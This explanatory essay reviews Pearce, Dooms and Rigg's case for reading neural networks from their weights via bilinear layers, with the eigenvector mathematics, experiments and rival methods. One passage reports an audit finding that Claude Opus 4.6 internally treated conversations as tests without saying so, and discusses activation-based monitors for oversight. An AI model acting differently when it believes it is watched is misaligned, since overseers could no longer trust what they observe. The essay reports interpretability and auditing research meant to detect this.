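# Michael Pearce's case for reading neural networks from their weights

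## Reading a network's activations or its weights: the positions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Most of its current methods work on *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a particular input. Michael Pearce, Thomas Dooms and Alice Rigg want the field to work on *weights* as well, the numbers that training fixes and that determine what the network computes on any input. They claim that activation methods can show which features are present inside a network, but that only the weights settle how the network formed those features and what the features do next.

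Suppose a language model has read "the soup was not good" and has to predict the next words. At the word "good", its working state is a long list of numbers called activations. One direction in that list, meaning one weighted combination of the numbers, is large whenever the current word expresses praise. Another is large whenever a negation came just before. Researchers call such a direction a *feature* if it appears to stand for something a person can name. The list then enters an *MLP layer*, the part of the network that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear step and multiplies by another matrix. Say this layer combines praise and negation into a new feature, "complaint", which later layers use to make "so I sent it back" a likely continuation.

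Someone who inspects the activations after the layer can see that the complaint feature is active, but not whether the layer built it from praise and negation or from a cruder cue, such as "soup" followed by "not". Comparing thousands of sentences would help, but the resulting rule might not hold for other sentences, whereas the weights contain the rule the layer actually follows.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) first made the case in *Weight-based Decomposition*, a preprint released that June. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), including new co-authors José Oramas and Lee Sharkey, extended it in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. The project began at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and was inspired by a short theoretical note that Sharkey wrote in 2023. MATS, which connects new researchers with mentors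 in AI alignment, supported Pearce and Rigg during the work. Dooms is a doctoral student who researches how to interpret networks from their weights. Pearce, who trained as a theoretical physicist, has since joined the interpretability company Goodfire. According to his MATS profile page, *Michael Pearce*, he applies interpretability methods to scientific models there.

### What activation methods can do

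The best-known activation method is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on activations they have collected from another model. For each list of activations x, the SAE produces an approximation of the form

x ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + …

Each f is a direction from a large fixed dictionary, and each z is its strength, which is zero for nearly every f on any one input. Training pushes the SAE towards a close approximation with few non-zero strengths. A good SAE would return a short list of active features for the soup sentence, perhaps including "complaint". A *transcoder* also uses a sparse dictionary, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so researchers can trace connections through the transcoder instead of the layer.

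One reason to study activations is that SAEs and transcoders need no change to the network, so they apply to any model whose activations a researcher can record, including models already in use. They also show what the network does on real inputs. A layer's weights contain every interaction the layer could perform, and many of these may never matter on any text people write. An auditor who wants to know why a model took a particular action has little use for a full list of possible interactions.

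Recent work has strengthened this case. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. They built it because an SAE's output is itself complicated and someone still has to interpret it. One copy of the language model describes an activation vector, a second copy tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone, and reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction accurate. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but never mentioned one in its output. That finding concerns particular conversations, so reading the weights alone would not have produced it. However, nothing in the training explicitly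 rewards a description for being faithful to the model, and a fluent sentence can be wrong, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

Practice has moved in the same direction. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to decompose whole networks into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why the team now favours research that can help safety work within about 18 months. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes the written reasoning a poorer safeguard. Investigations of misbehaviour also tend to depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted, and activations are the natural place to look for this. Tools that translate activations into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team says they are not yet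 reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where researchers can measure whether they have succeeded.

### The argument for changing the layer

Pearce and colleagues call the SAE approach successful but argue that it has a gap, because an SAE learns its dictionary from data its makers chose. If that data held few restaurant complaints, the dictionary may have no feature for them. Whatever the dictionary cannot express ends up in an error term, the difference between x and its approximation. The network still uses all of x, but the explanation covers only the part that the dictionary captures.

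Even a perfect dictionary would leave open how one feature gives rise to another. A common way to find out is to use gradients: take the layer at one input, measure how much the output changes for a small change in each input feature, and treat those slopes as the explanation. A toy neuron shows what can go wrong. Let n be 1 if the negation feature is present and 0 if not, let p do the same for praise, and let the neuron compute

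complaint = ReLU(n + p − 1)

where ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. On the soup sentence both slopes are 1, so the gradient explanation predicts that deleting both features will lower the output by 2. The true drop is 1. On a sentence with neither feature both slopes are 0, and the same procedure now yields the explanation that neither feature matters. Each set of slopes is correct at the input where the researcher measured it and misleading elsewhere.

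Pearce and colleagues make this criticism more generally in the ICLR paper. They argue that gradient-based approximations carry weak guarantees of generalisation and that transcoders also depend on an input dataset. Both methods may therefore fail on inputs unlike the ones researchers used, and both may miss part of the nonlinear computation. In the earlier preprint, Pearce and colleagues also argued that a transcoder ends up circumventing the MLP layer. Its user learns how the transcoder works and has to assume that the layer works the same way.

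The weights of an ordinary layer are hard to interpret because of its *element-wise nonlinearity*, a function such as ReLU that the layer applies to each neuron separately. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg argue in *Bilinear Decomposition*, a web post from July 2024, that a ReLU means nothing without an input, since a small change in the input can switch it on. Adding a sarcasm feature s to the toy neuron, for example, changes its formula to ReLU(n + p + s − 1). When s is 1, the neuron computes n + p, so negation alone now produces a complaint. The weights on n and p therefore don't determine how negation and praise combine, because that also depends on s and, in a real layer, on everything else in the input. Features are also usually combinations of neurons, but ReLU acts on neurons one at a time, so a researcher cannot rewrite the layer in terms of features and keep its simple form.

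Pearce and his co-authors respond by changing the layer to a *bilinear layer*, whose only nonlinear step is multiplying the outputs of two linear maps of the same input. A bilinear neuron could compute the complaint feature as n × p. The weights then give that pair of features one fixed coefficient, whatever else the input contains, and the whole layer becomes a table of such coefficients that linear algebra can decompose exactly.

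The idea of using bilinear layers for interpretability comes from Lee Sharkey's *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023). Sharkey observed that bilinear layers perform better than standard MLP layers in language models and only slightly worse than the best available layers, while being much easier to analyse. Nelson Elhage and colleagues had earlier developed a mathematical framework for transformers, the networks behind current language models, but it covered only versions without MLP layers. Sharkey saw a way to extend it to transformers that include them. More speculatively, he hoped that if researchers understood how a network constructs its features, they might not need to list them all, since a large model may have exponentially many.

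Earlier attempts to build interpretable networks often made the network base its output on concepts that humans chose in advance. That usually takes labelled data for every concept, and it reduces accuracy, because the chosen concepts are seldom the best ones for the task. A bilinear layer changes only the form of the computation and doesn't restrict which concepts the network learns.

Reading a network's weights is attractive for safety because it might provide guarantees. If researchers have identified a circuit (the set of interactions behind some behaviour) in a bilinear layer, they can also compute the part of the weights that the circuit leaves out. The size of that remainder limits how much it can change the layer's output for any input of a given magnitude. Testing on examples cannot establish such a limit, because an untested input might exceed it. Pearce and colleagues write that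 one "could plausibly" prove such bounds, so the idea is still a conjecture. Even a proven bound would apply only to one layer's output, not to the behaviour of the whole model.

Pearce's weight-based analysis of language models still relies on activations. Before using the weights, someone must choose an *output direction*, the combination of the layer's outputs they want explained. A small image classifier has a ready-made direction for each digit's score. The middle layers of a deep language model have no such labeled directions, so the ICLR paper takes its directions from SAEs and lists the resulting dependence on a dataset among its limitations. The method describes exactly how a layer computes a given feature, but the choice of features still depends on data. Pearce has also studied SAEs themselves. His publications in ML Anthology's *Pearce, Michael T* include a paper on whether SAEs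 find canonical units of analysis and another that treats SAE explanations as a form of compression.

A drawback of the proposal is that hardly anyone uses the kind of network it applies to. Current language models mostly have SwiGLU layers, which are bilinear layers with a nonlinearity added to one of the two maps. The nonlinearity prevents an exact reading of the weights, so a developer would have to train a new model with bilinear layers or convert an existing one.

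### Reading ordinary networks as they are

Other researchers also want to read weights but would rather not change the network to do so. Their most developed method, *parameter decomposition*, looks for a way to split a network's weight matrices into simple parts that each have their own role. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), including Sharkey, whose note started the bilinear work, applied it to a full language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The group objects to transcoders for reasons close to Pearce's. A transcoder has a different mathematical form from the network, which makes it hard to relate the transcoder's account to the network's actual parameters or to predict what the network will do on different data.

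The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each piece picks up one direction v in the incoming activations and writes one direction u to the output. Infinitely many sums of this kind add up to the same matrix. The method searches for one in which any given input needs as few pieces as possible. A second network, which trains alongside, predicts which pieces the model needs at each position in a text. The procedure then removes the supposedly unneeded pieces, wholly or in part, and deliberately hunts for the combinations of removals that do the most damage. If the output survives even those, the pieces that remain are a credible account of the computation.

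The test case was a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, its 24 matrices yielded about 10,000 pieces, many of which were active in recognisable contexts. In "the princess lost her crown", the pieces the model needed to predict "her" formed two pathways. One carried a signal for femaleness forward from "princess", and the other responded to the verb "lost" by favouring object pronouns. The researchers also found a piece that recognised the eyes of emoticons and rewrote it by hand to favour the letter "o", after which the model predicted a shocked face for every emoticon. The edit required no training, but conventional fine-tuning performed somewhat better.

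This is good evidence that the weights of an ordinary network have parts that a person can name and alter, and it covers attention layers, which transcoders handle badly. The method still depends on data, though, because the search judges the importance of each piece text by text. It could therefore misjudge a piece that matters only on some rare kind of input. The method also leaves the nonlinearities in place, and Goodfire describes its graphs of how the pieces interact as rough approximations. The model, at 67 million parameters, is tiny by current standards, and Goodfire expects the technique to need further changes before it works on much larger ones.

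A bolder suggestion is that ordinary networks may need no decomposition. Each neuron in an MLP layer has its own incoming and outgoing weights. If a neuron has one identifiable function, a researcher can see from those weights what feeds into it and what it feeds into. Researchers gave up on this approach because so many neurons seemed *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated things. A famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

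In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread this evidence. The essay treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The essay attributes much of the apparent muddle to neurons that came to detect related patterns during training, such as one that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single job.

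More systematic work points the same way. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at every step in a larger Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of the neurons, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages in which a neuron fires from random text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions, which helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained in. This is a safety use of weights in models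 with ordinary architectures.

The neuron view becomes less practical as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token (a word or part of one) to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if a researcher understood every neuron in a large model, the explanation of a single prediction could still be too long to follow.

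If Cammarata is even roughly right, Pearce's case is less urgent, since part of its appeal was that nobody could understand ordinary MLP layers without a substitute. His approach still has the advantage of exactness, because researchers learn what an ordinary neuron does largely by running text through the model and observing when the neuron activates, and the nonlinearity is still an obstacle to working out its full behavior from its weights.

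Whether that exactness is worth a new architecture depends on whether the directions that linear algebra extracts from the weights mean anything. An exact decomposition can still consist of parts that no person can name, and Pearce and colleagues say that nothing guarantees each part a single meaning. It also depends on whether swapping the layer is practical for developers, and whether the method still works in a network with dozens of layers and attention between them. If the directions are meaningful but the method works only in shallow networks, it will be good for studying toy models, and the monitors that Anthropic runs will go on reading activations.

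## How a bilinear layer is read from its weights

A bilinear layer differs from an ordinary MLP layer only in its middle step. If x is the list of activations entering the layer and W, V and P are weight matrices, the usual choices are

ReLU layer: P · ReLU(Wx)

SwiGLU layer: P · (Wx ⊙ Swish(Vx))

bilinear layer: P · (Wx ⊙ Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so (2, 3) ⊙ (4, 5) = (8, 15). Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Each row of W and the matching row of V belong to one hidden neuron, and P combines the hidden neurons' values into the layer's outputs. The bilinear step before P is g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) traces the name "bilinear" to earlier work by Dauphin and colleagues, who made the layer by removing the nonlinearity from a gated one.

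A ReLU layer also multiplies Wx by a list of ones and zeros that depends on which neurons the input switches on. In a bilinear layer the multiplier is Vx, which is a linear function of the input, as Sharkey points out in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*.

### From products to a table

Take one hidden neuron, and let w be its row of W and v its row of V. Multiplying out the brackets gives

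(w·x)(v·x) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢ vⱼ xᵢ xⱼ = xᵀ(w vᵀ)x

The matrix w vᵀ has wᵢvⱼ in row i and column j. Pearce and colleagues call it an *interaction matrix*, because this entry is the weight on the product of inputs i and j in the neuron's value.

Stacking the neurons' matrices and mixing them with P produces a table with three axes, the *bilinear tensor*:

B(k, i, j) = Σₐ P(k, a) W(a, i) V(a, j)

Here k picks an output of the layer, i and j pick two inputs, and the sum runs over the hidden neurons. To explain a particular output direction u, one adds up the slices of the tensor in the proportions that u prescribes:

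Q = Σₖ uₖ B(k, ·, ·)

The output along u is then xᵀQx. If the layer's outputs are digit scores, u might pick out the score for 5. It might also pick out the score for 5 minus the score for 3, which would explain why the network scores one digit higher than the other. In that case Q is the difference between the two digits' matrices.

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the full tensor at about 69 billion entries per layer for a bilinear version of the language model LLaMA-3-8B. The three weight matrices that define the tensor hold only about 176 million. A researcher can instead compute Q directly from the weight matrices as Wᵀ D V, where D is a diagonal matrix that lists how much each hidden neuron contributes to u. At LLaMA's size, Q has about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

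A SwiGLU layer has no such tensor. Stacking its three weight matrices gives a three-way block, but *Tensor Methods for Language Models* explains that this block does not represent the operation the layer performs.

### Why only the symmetric part matters

The matrix Q contains redundant information. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number, the output depends only on the sum of Q₁₂ and Q₂₁, so replacing both entries with their average leaves the output unchanged. Doing this for every pair gives the symmetric part of Q, ½(Q + Qᵀ). The discarded part, A, is antisymmetric, meaning that Aᵢⱼ = −Aⱼᵢ, so its contributions cancel in pairs and xᵀAx is zero for every x.

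Symmetrising also removes arbitrary details of how training stored the computation. For example, swapping W and V changes the weights but not the function. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric tensors are equal. The symmetric tensor therefore describes what a layer computes but not which neurons compute it. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to build a measure of similarity between networks.

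Symmetry also makes the next step possible. An *eigenvector* of Q is a direction e that Q stretches or flips without turning, so that Qe = λe, and the number λ is its *eigenvalue*. The spectral theorem guarantees that a real symmetric matrix such as Q has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other, whereas a general matrix may have complex eigenvalues or too few eigenvectors to describe it.

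The eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles because Q is symmetric. Suppose that Qe = λe and Qf = μf. By symmetry, e·(Qf) equals (Qe)·f, so μ(e·f) = λ(e·f). If λ and μ differ, e·f must be zero. If they are equal, we can choose perpendicular eigenvectors. Symmetry also makes the eigenvalues real. Let z be an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, possibly with complex entries, and let z* be its conjugate transpose. Symmetry makes z*Qz equal to its own complex conjugate, so it is real. It also equals λ times the squared length of z, so λ is real too.

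With eigenvectors of length one, Q is the sum of the matrices λᵢeᵢeᵢᵀ, and the output along u becomes

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ·x)²

Evaluating the layer in this form means measuring how far the input points along each eigenvector, squaring the result, multiplying by the eigenvalue and adding up the terms. Each term involves only one eigenvector, whereas the original table had a term for every pair of inputs.

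### An AND gate in full

A neuron with two inputs and weights w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) outputs x₁x₂. This product is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when either is 0, so the neuron acts as an AND gate on inputs of 0 and 1. If x₁ stands for negation and x₂ for praise, this is the bilinear complaint neuron from the soup example.

The matrix w vᵀ has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Its only eigenvalue is 0, so an eigenvector analysis at this stage would miss the computation altogether. After symmetrising, the rows of Q are (0, ½) and (½, 0). Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue ½. Multiplying Q by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −½. Dividing both by √2 gives them length one, and the output is

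x₁x₂ = ½ · ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ · ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

| Input (x₁, x₂) | From (1, 1)/√2 | From (1, −1)/√2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A single active input activates both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions cancel. When both inputs are active, x₁ − x₂ is zero, so only the positive contribution remains. The two eigenvectors have to be read together, because someone who looked only at the positive one would wrongly conclude that negation alone produces a quarter of the full complaint output. Pearce and colleagues found a similar pair in a small trained language model, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66.

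The last row of the table follows from the squaring. An input and its negative give the same output, so the neuron is an AND gate only when its inputs are not negative. For the same reason, the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. (−1, −1)/√2 is equivalent to (1, 1)/√2, and software may return either. The sign of the eigenvalue does matter, because it determines whether the direction raises or lowers the output.

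The contributions of an eigenvector's positive and negative entries can also cancel before squaring. The direction (1, −1)/√2 contributes when exactly one of the two inputs is present, but not when both are. Pearce and colleagues compare this to an XOR gate.

Every bilinear neuron has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, ½(w·v + |w||v|) and ½(w·v − |w||v|). An output direction can have more than two only if it combines several neurons.

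### Working with what is already known

How a researcher uses the tensor depends on which features they already have. Someone with feature dictionaries for both the layer's inputs and its outputs, for example from SAEs, can rewrite the whole tensor in terms of those features. Each entry then gives how strongly input features b and c together contribute to output feature a, for example how strongly negation and praise together contribute to complaint. For one six-layer model in the ICLR paper, with 512 activations at each position and an SAE dictionary four times as large (2,048 features), the tensor has more than 8 billion entries. But only 30 SAE features can be active at once, so at most 465 distinct pairs of input features matter on any given input, counting each feature's pair with itself. A drawback is that this analysis inherits the SAE's error term.

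Researchers who have output directions but no input dictionary can use the eigenvectors of Q to find the relevant input directions. Keeping the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q for any number kept. When a few eigenvectors describe Q almost completely, the matrix has *low rank* and there is much less to interpret.

Without any features, researchers can use the tensor to find output directions to study. Pearce and colleagues use a form of *higher-order singular value decomposition*, a technique Sharkey had proposed for bilinear layers. They merge the two input axes into one, which turns the tensor into a matrix with a row for every output and a column for every pair of inputs. A standard singular value decomposition of this matrix gives a ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix, which has eigenvectors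 as before.

In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the top-ranked direction roughly separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. Pearce and colleagues did not find the results much easier to interpret than those from decomposing each digit's score. They expect the technique to be more useful for networks with many output classes, but also to require more computation.

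### Biases and convolutions

Most of the bilinear models that Pearce and colleagues analysed have no *biases*, the constants that many layers add after multiplying by a weight matrix. With biases b and c, one neuron computes

(w·x + b)(v·x + c) = (w·x)(v·x) + (c w + b v)·x + bc

The first term is the interaction between inputs, the second responds to each input separately, and the third is constant. In an ordinary layer a bias only shifts a neuron's value before the nonlinearity, but here it also creates a linear term. For example, with w = (−1, 0), v = (0, −1) and both biases equal to 1, the neuron computes (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), which is 1 only when both inputs are absent. A layer without biases cannot do this because it outputs zero whenever its input is zero.

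A layer with biases becomes purely quadratic if we append a constant 1 to x and the biases to w and v, which adds one row and one column to Q. Pearce and colleagues report that leaving biases out did no harm in most of their experiments, and that training often doesn't use the extra flexibility biases provide.

The method also works on *convolutional layers*, which slide small filters across an image and apply the same weights at every position. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, replaced each filter and its ReLU with the product of two filters. Flattening the patch under the filters into a list makes this product an ordinary bilinear neuron. The neuron's eigenvectors have the shape of the patch, so they are filters too, and the paper calls them eigenfilters.

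An output direction for a bilinear convolutional layer mixes its channels, the separate maps that its filters produce, but doesn't specify a position. A concept like "there is cheese at this spot in the maze" involves both channels and position. Oozeer and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the concept from activations. They used singular value decomposition to separate the probe's weights into channel patterns and spatial patterns, and took the leading channel patterns as output directions.

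Oozeer and colleagues' bilinear network matched, and occasionally beat, a similar ReLU network on four games from ProcGen, a collection of video games whose levels a program generates. In the maze game, the agent still solved nearly every maze when the researchers kept only one eigenvector for each action in the final layer. Keeping two eigenfilters per channel fully restored the agent's performance, but this test removed nothing, because each channel is the product of two filters and so has only two non-zero eigenvalues. The researchers also found the eigenfilters hard to interpret without data, and the inputs that activated an eigenvector most strongly tended to be uninformative, so they relied on probes.

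### What "exact" covers

In the 2024 preprint, Pearce and colleagues describe the decomposition as fully equivalent to the model's original computations. The sum over all the eigenvectors does equal the layer's output along u for any input, including inputs unlike the training data. In practice, people look at a few large eigenvectors and ignore the rest, which gives only an approximation. For example, the AND gate without its negative eigenvector returns ¼ instead of 0 for the input (1, 0).

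The error is at most the largest discarded eigenvalue, in absolute value, times the squared length of the input. For the AND gate this limit is ½ · |x|², and the input (1, −1) reaches it, since the true output is −1 and the shortened sum gives 0. Because the limit grows with the square of the input's length, discarding a small eigenvalue can still cause a large error when activations are large.

An exact decomposition can also have eigenvectors that are not meaningful individually. In the complaint neuron, the meaningful inputs are negation and praise, but the eigenvectors are their sum and their difference. Eigenvectors can blend features even when the output depends on each feature separately. Suppose an output is (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are unit vectors for two meaningful features and a·b = 0.6. The eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. Neither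 eigenvector matches a feature, because the eigenvectors must be perpendicular and a and b are not. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition may split a feature across several eigenvectors in this way, and suggest combining it with other techniques such as dictionary learning.

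## Do the eigenvectors show what the network computes?

Pearce and colleagues first looked for meaningful eigenvectors in small image classifiers, where a researcher can draw an eigenvector as a picture. They then looked in language models, where the checks have to be less direct.

### Digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues trained the classifiers on two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Each classifier has a linear map from pixels to activations, a bilinear layer and a linear map to ten class scores. They took each class score in turn as the output direction, computed its eigenvectors and used the first linear map to turn them into images.

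The top positive eigenvectors for digits mostly look like a whole digit or one of its strokes. For the digit 5, the first two respond to the top horizontal stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but they generally pick out shapes that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. The clothing eigenvectors act more like edge detectors, such as one for trousers that responds to the gap between the legs.

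Some eigenvectors make sense only in combination. In the 2024 preprint, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expect a negative eigenvector that detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image to cancel this response, much as the two halves of the AND gate cancel each other.

In the same preprint, a classifier with 300 activations lost less than 1% of its accuracy when the researchers kept only ten eigenvectors per digit. The computation is therefore compact, although its individual parts may still mean nothing on their own. In the ICLR paper, the top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction, so the eigenvectors are not accidents of the random starting weights.

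The eigenvectors depend heavily on how the network is trained, however. Without regularisation, they had large values near the edges of the image, where digits rarely reach, probably because the network had overfitted to a few unusual images. Adding random noise to each layer's input during training removed these values and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. The overfitting was obvious from the weights but barely noticeable from the accuracy. According to the main text of the ICLR paper, input noise also lowers the rank of the interaction matrices, but measurements in the paper's appendix show the opposite. Noise increased the number of important eigenvectors, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced it.

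### Recovering a rule and fooling a classifier

People easily see patterns in blurry pictures, so a resemblance to strokes is fairly weak evidence. A better test is a network whose rule somebody already knows. In 2023 Stephen Casper challenged interpretability researchers with a network he published that labels MNIST images "true" or "false" by a hidden rule. The label is "true" if the image closely resembles one particular picture of a 1, or that picture with light and dark reversed. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out the rule using a combination of methods, along with the original dataset and a hint.

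Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to Casper's network, which isn't bilinear, so they trained a bilinear model on the same task. They used the "true" score minus the "false" score as the output direction and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target image. That eigenvector was enough to do the task. It also detects the target image with light and dark reversed, because this flips the sign of each pixel's difference from average brightness, and squaring removes the sign. The model needed biases to set the threshold for a match. Two smaller eigenvectors seemed to fit quirks of the training images and disappeared under stronger regularisation.

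Reading the weights recovered the rule without the dataset or a hint, which is a real success. But the rule suits the method unusually well, since it amounts to one squared projection, which a single eigenvector computes, and a threshold.

The eigenvectors can also be used to interfere with a classifier. Pearce and colleagues built *adversarial masks*, patterns that make the network misread an image when someone adds them to it, without running a single image through the network. Adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 directly would be imprecise, because it overlaps with eigenvectors for other digits. They instead took a set of eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … and solved for masks m₁, m₂, … such that

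vⱼ · mᵢ = 1 if i = j, and 0 otherwise

so that each mask activates one eigenvector in the set and leaves the others alone. The masks for 3 don't look like a 3. Adding them nevertheless led the classifier to mistake other digits for 3s, and accuracy fell much further than when the researchers shuffled the pixels of the same masks.

A large enough push along an eigenvector has to change the score. The comparison with shuffled masks is more informative because it shows that the particular pattern matters. For a network trained without noise, the researchers also made a mask that changed only outer pixels, each active in fewer than 1% of images. Someone who had studied only typical digits would have had little reason to examine those pixels, yet this mask also fooled the network more than a random one did.

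### Stories and negation

In the 2024 preprint, Pearce and colleagues studied a one-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A model this shallow needs no SAE, because its inputs and outputs correspond directly to words. They looked at what makes the model predict a quotation mark. In one attention head, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier words, 99 of the 100 strongest weights paired a verb of speech, such as "shout" or "whisper", with a comma or colon.

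The researchers also computed eigenvectors for the word "swim". At first these mostly captured grammar that would suit any verb, so the researchers subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs. One positive eigenvector then responded to sentences about aquatic animals, and a negative one to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The top positive eigenvector was less tidy, responding both to "love to" and to putting on clothes, apparently because "swim" can begin "swimsuit". The researchers computed these directions from the weights but still needed data to interpret them, because they named each direction by looking at the text that activated it most.

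The best-developed example comes from a six-layer TinyStories model with about 33 million parameters. Suppose a story is going badly and the model predicts a word like "bad" or "sad". If the next word is "not", the model should switch to predicting "good", since "not good" fits the story's mood. An SAE feature in the output of one MLP layer makes this switch, and Pearce and colleagues call it the not-good feature.

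The circuit's strongest interactions pair a negation feature with a feature that promotes negative words. Neither kind interacts much with itself, so the layer needs both, as in the AND gate. The circuit's two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, also resemble the AND gate's. The self-interactions of any two perpendicular directions in the plane that their eigenvectors span add up to the sum of these eigenvalues, which is only −0.04.

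An approximation that keeps only these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation overall, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variance, so the circuit captures the main idea but misses much of the detail. The researchers also say they cherry-picked this circuit.

### How typical is the example?

Pearce and colleagues tested the two-eigenvector approximation on many SAE features in three models, the largest with 16 layers and 335 million parameters. Most features had a correlation above 0.75 with their approximation. This is the strongest evidence that simple interactions are common in language models and not just in a chosen example.

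However, the researchers measured the correlation only on inputs where the feature was active, because inactive values are mostly noise and correlations there are generally lower. But an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all inputs, so an approximation could respond to thousands of wrong sentences and still score well. The result shows that two eigenvectors can often predict how strongly a feature activates once it is active, but it doesn't show that they can predict when it will be active. The researchers also didn't check whether a person could interpret the eigenvectors of all these features.

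An appendix to the ICLR paper complicates the picture further. The researchers trained five SAEs on the same layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before, and repeated the two-eigenvector test:

| Relative SAE training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| SAE reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

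The language model's weights were identical in all five cases, so the change came entirely from the output directions that the SAEs supplied. Low rank is therefore a property of the layer and the chosen direction together. Longer training may bring an SAE closer to the directions that the layer really computes, and those directions may happen to be simple. The rising correlation fits this encouraging interpretation but doesn't prove it, because nobody tested whether the later features were more meaningful or had more effect on the model. It is more certain that relying on reconstruction error, which hardly changed, could lead a researcher to stop training too early and wrongly conclude that the layer's computations were complicated.

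### Whose features?

Dependence on SAEs matters more if good SAEs can find different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which Pearce and Sharkey co-wrote, argues that they can. The researchers tested whether SAE features form a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained SAEs of eight sizes on the language model GPT-2 Small and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Larger SAEs had their own drawback, since their features often combined several simpler ones. When the researchers trained a second SAE on the first one's feature directions, a feature for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

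The choice of output direction affects what a weight-based analysis finds. If the Einstein direction is a weighted sum of three simpler directions, its interaction matrix is the same weighted sum of their interaction matrices. Eigenvectors don't combine this way, so a researcher who starts from "Einstein" gets a different list of input directions from one who starts from "scientist". Both lists are exact, and researchers can't tell from the weights alone which is the better explanation.

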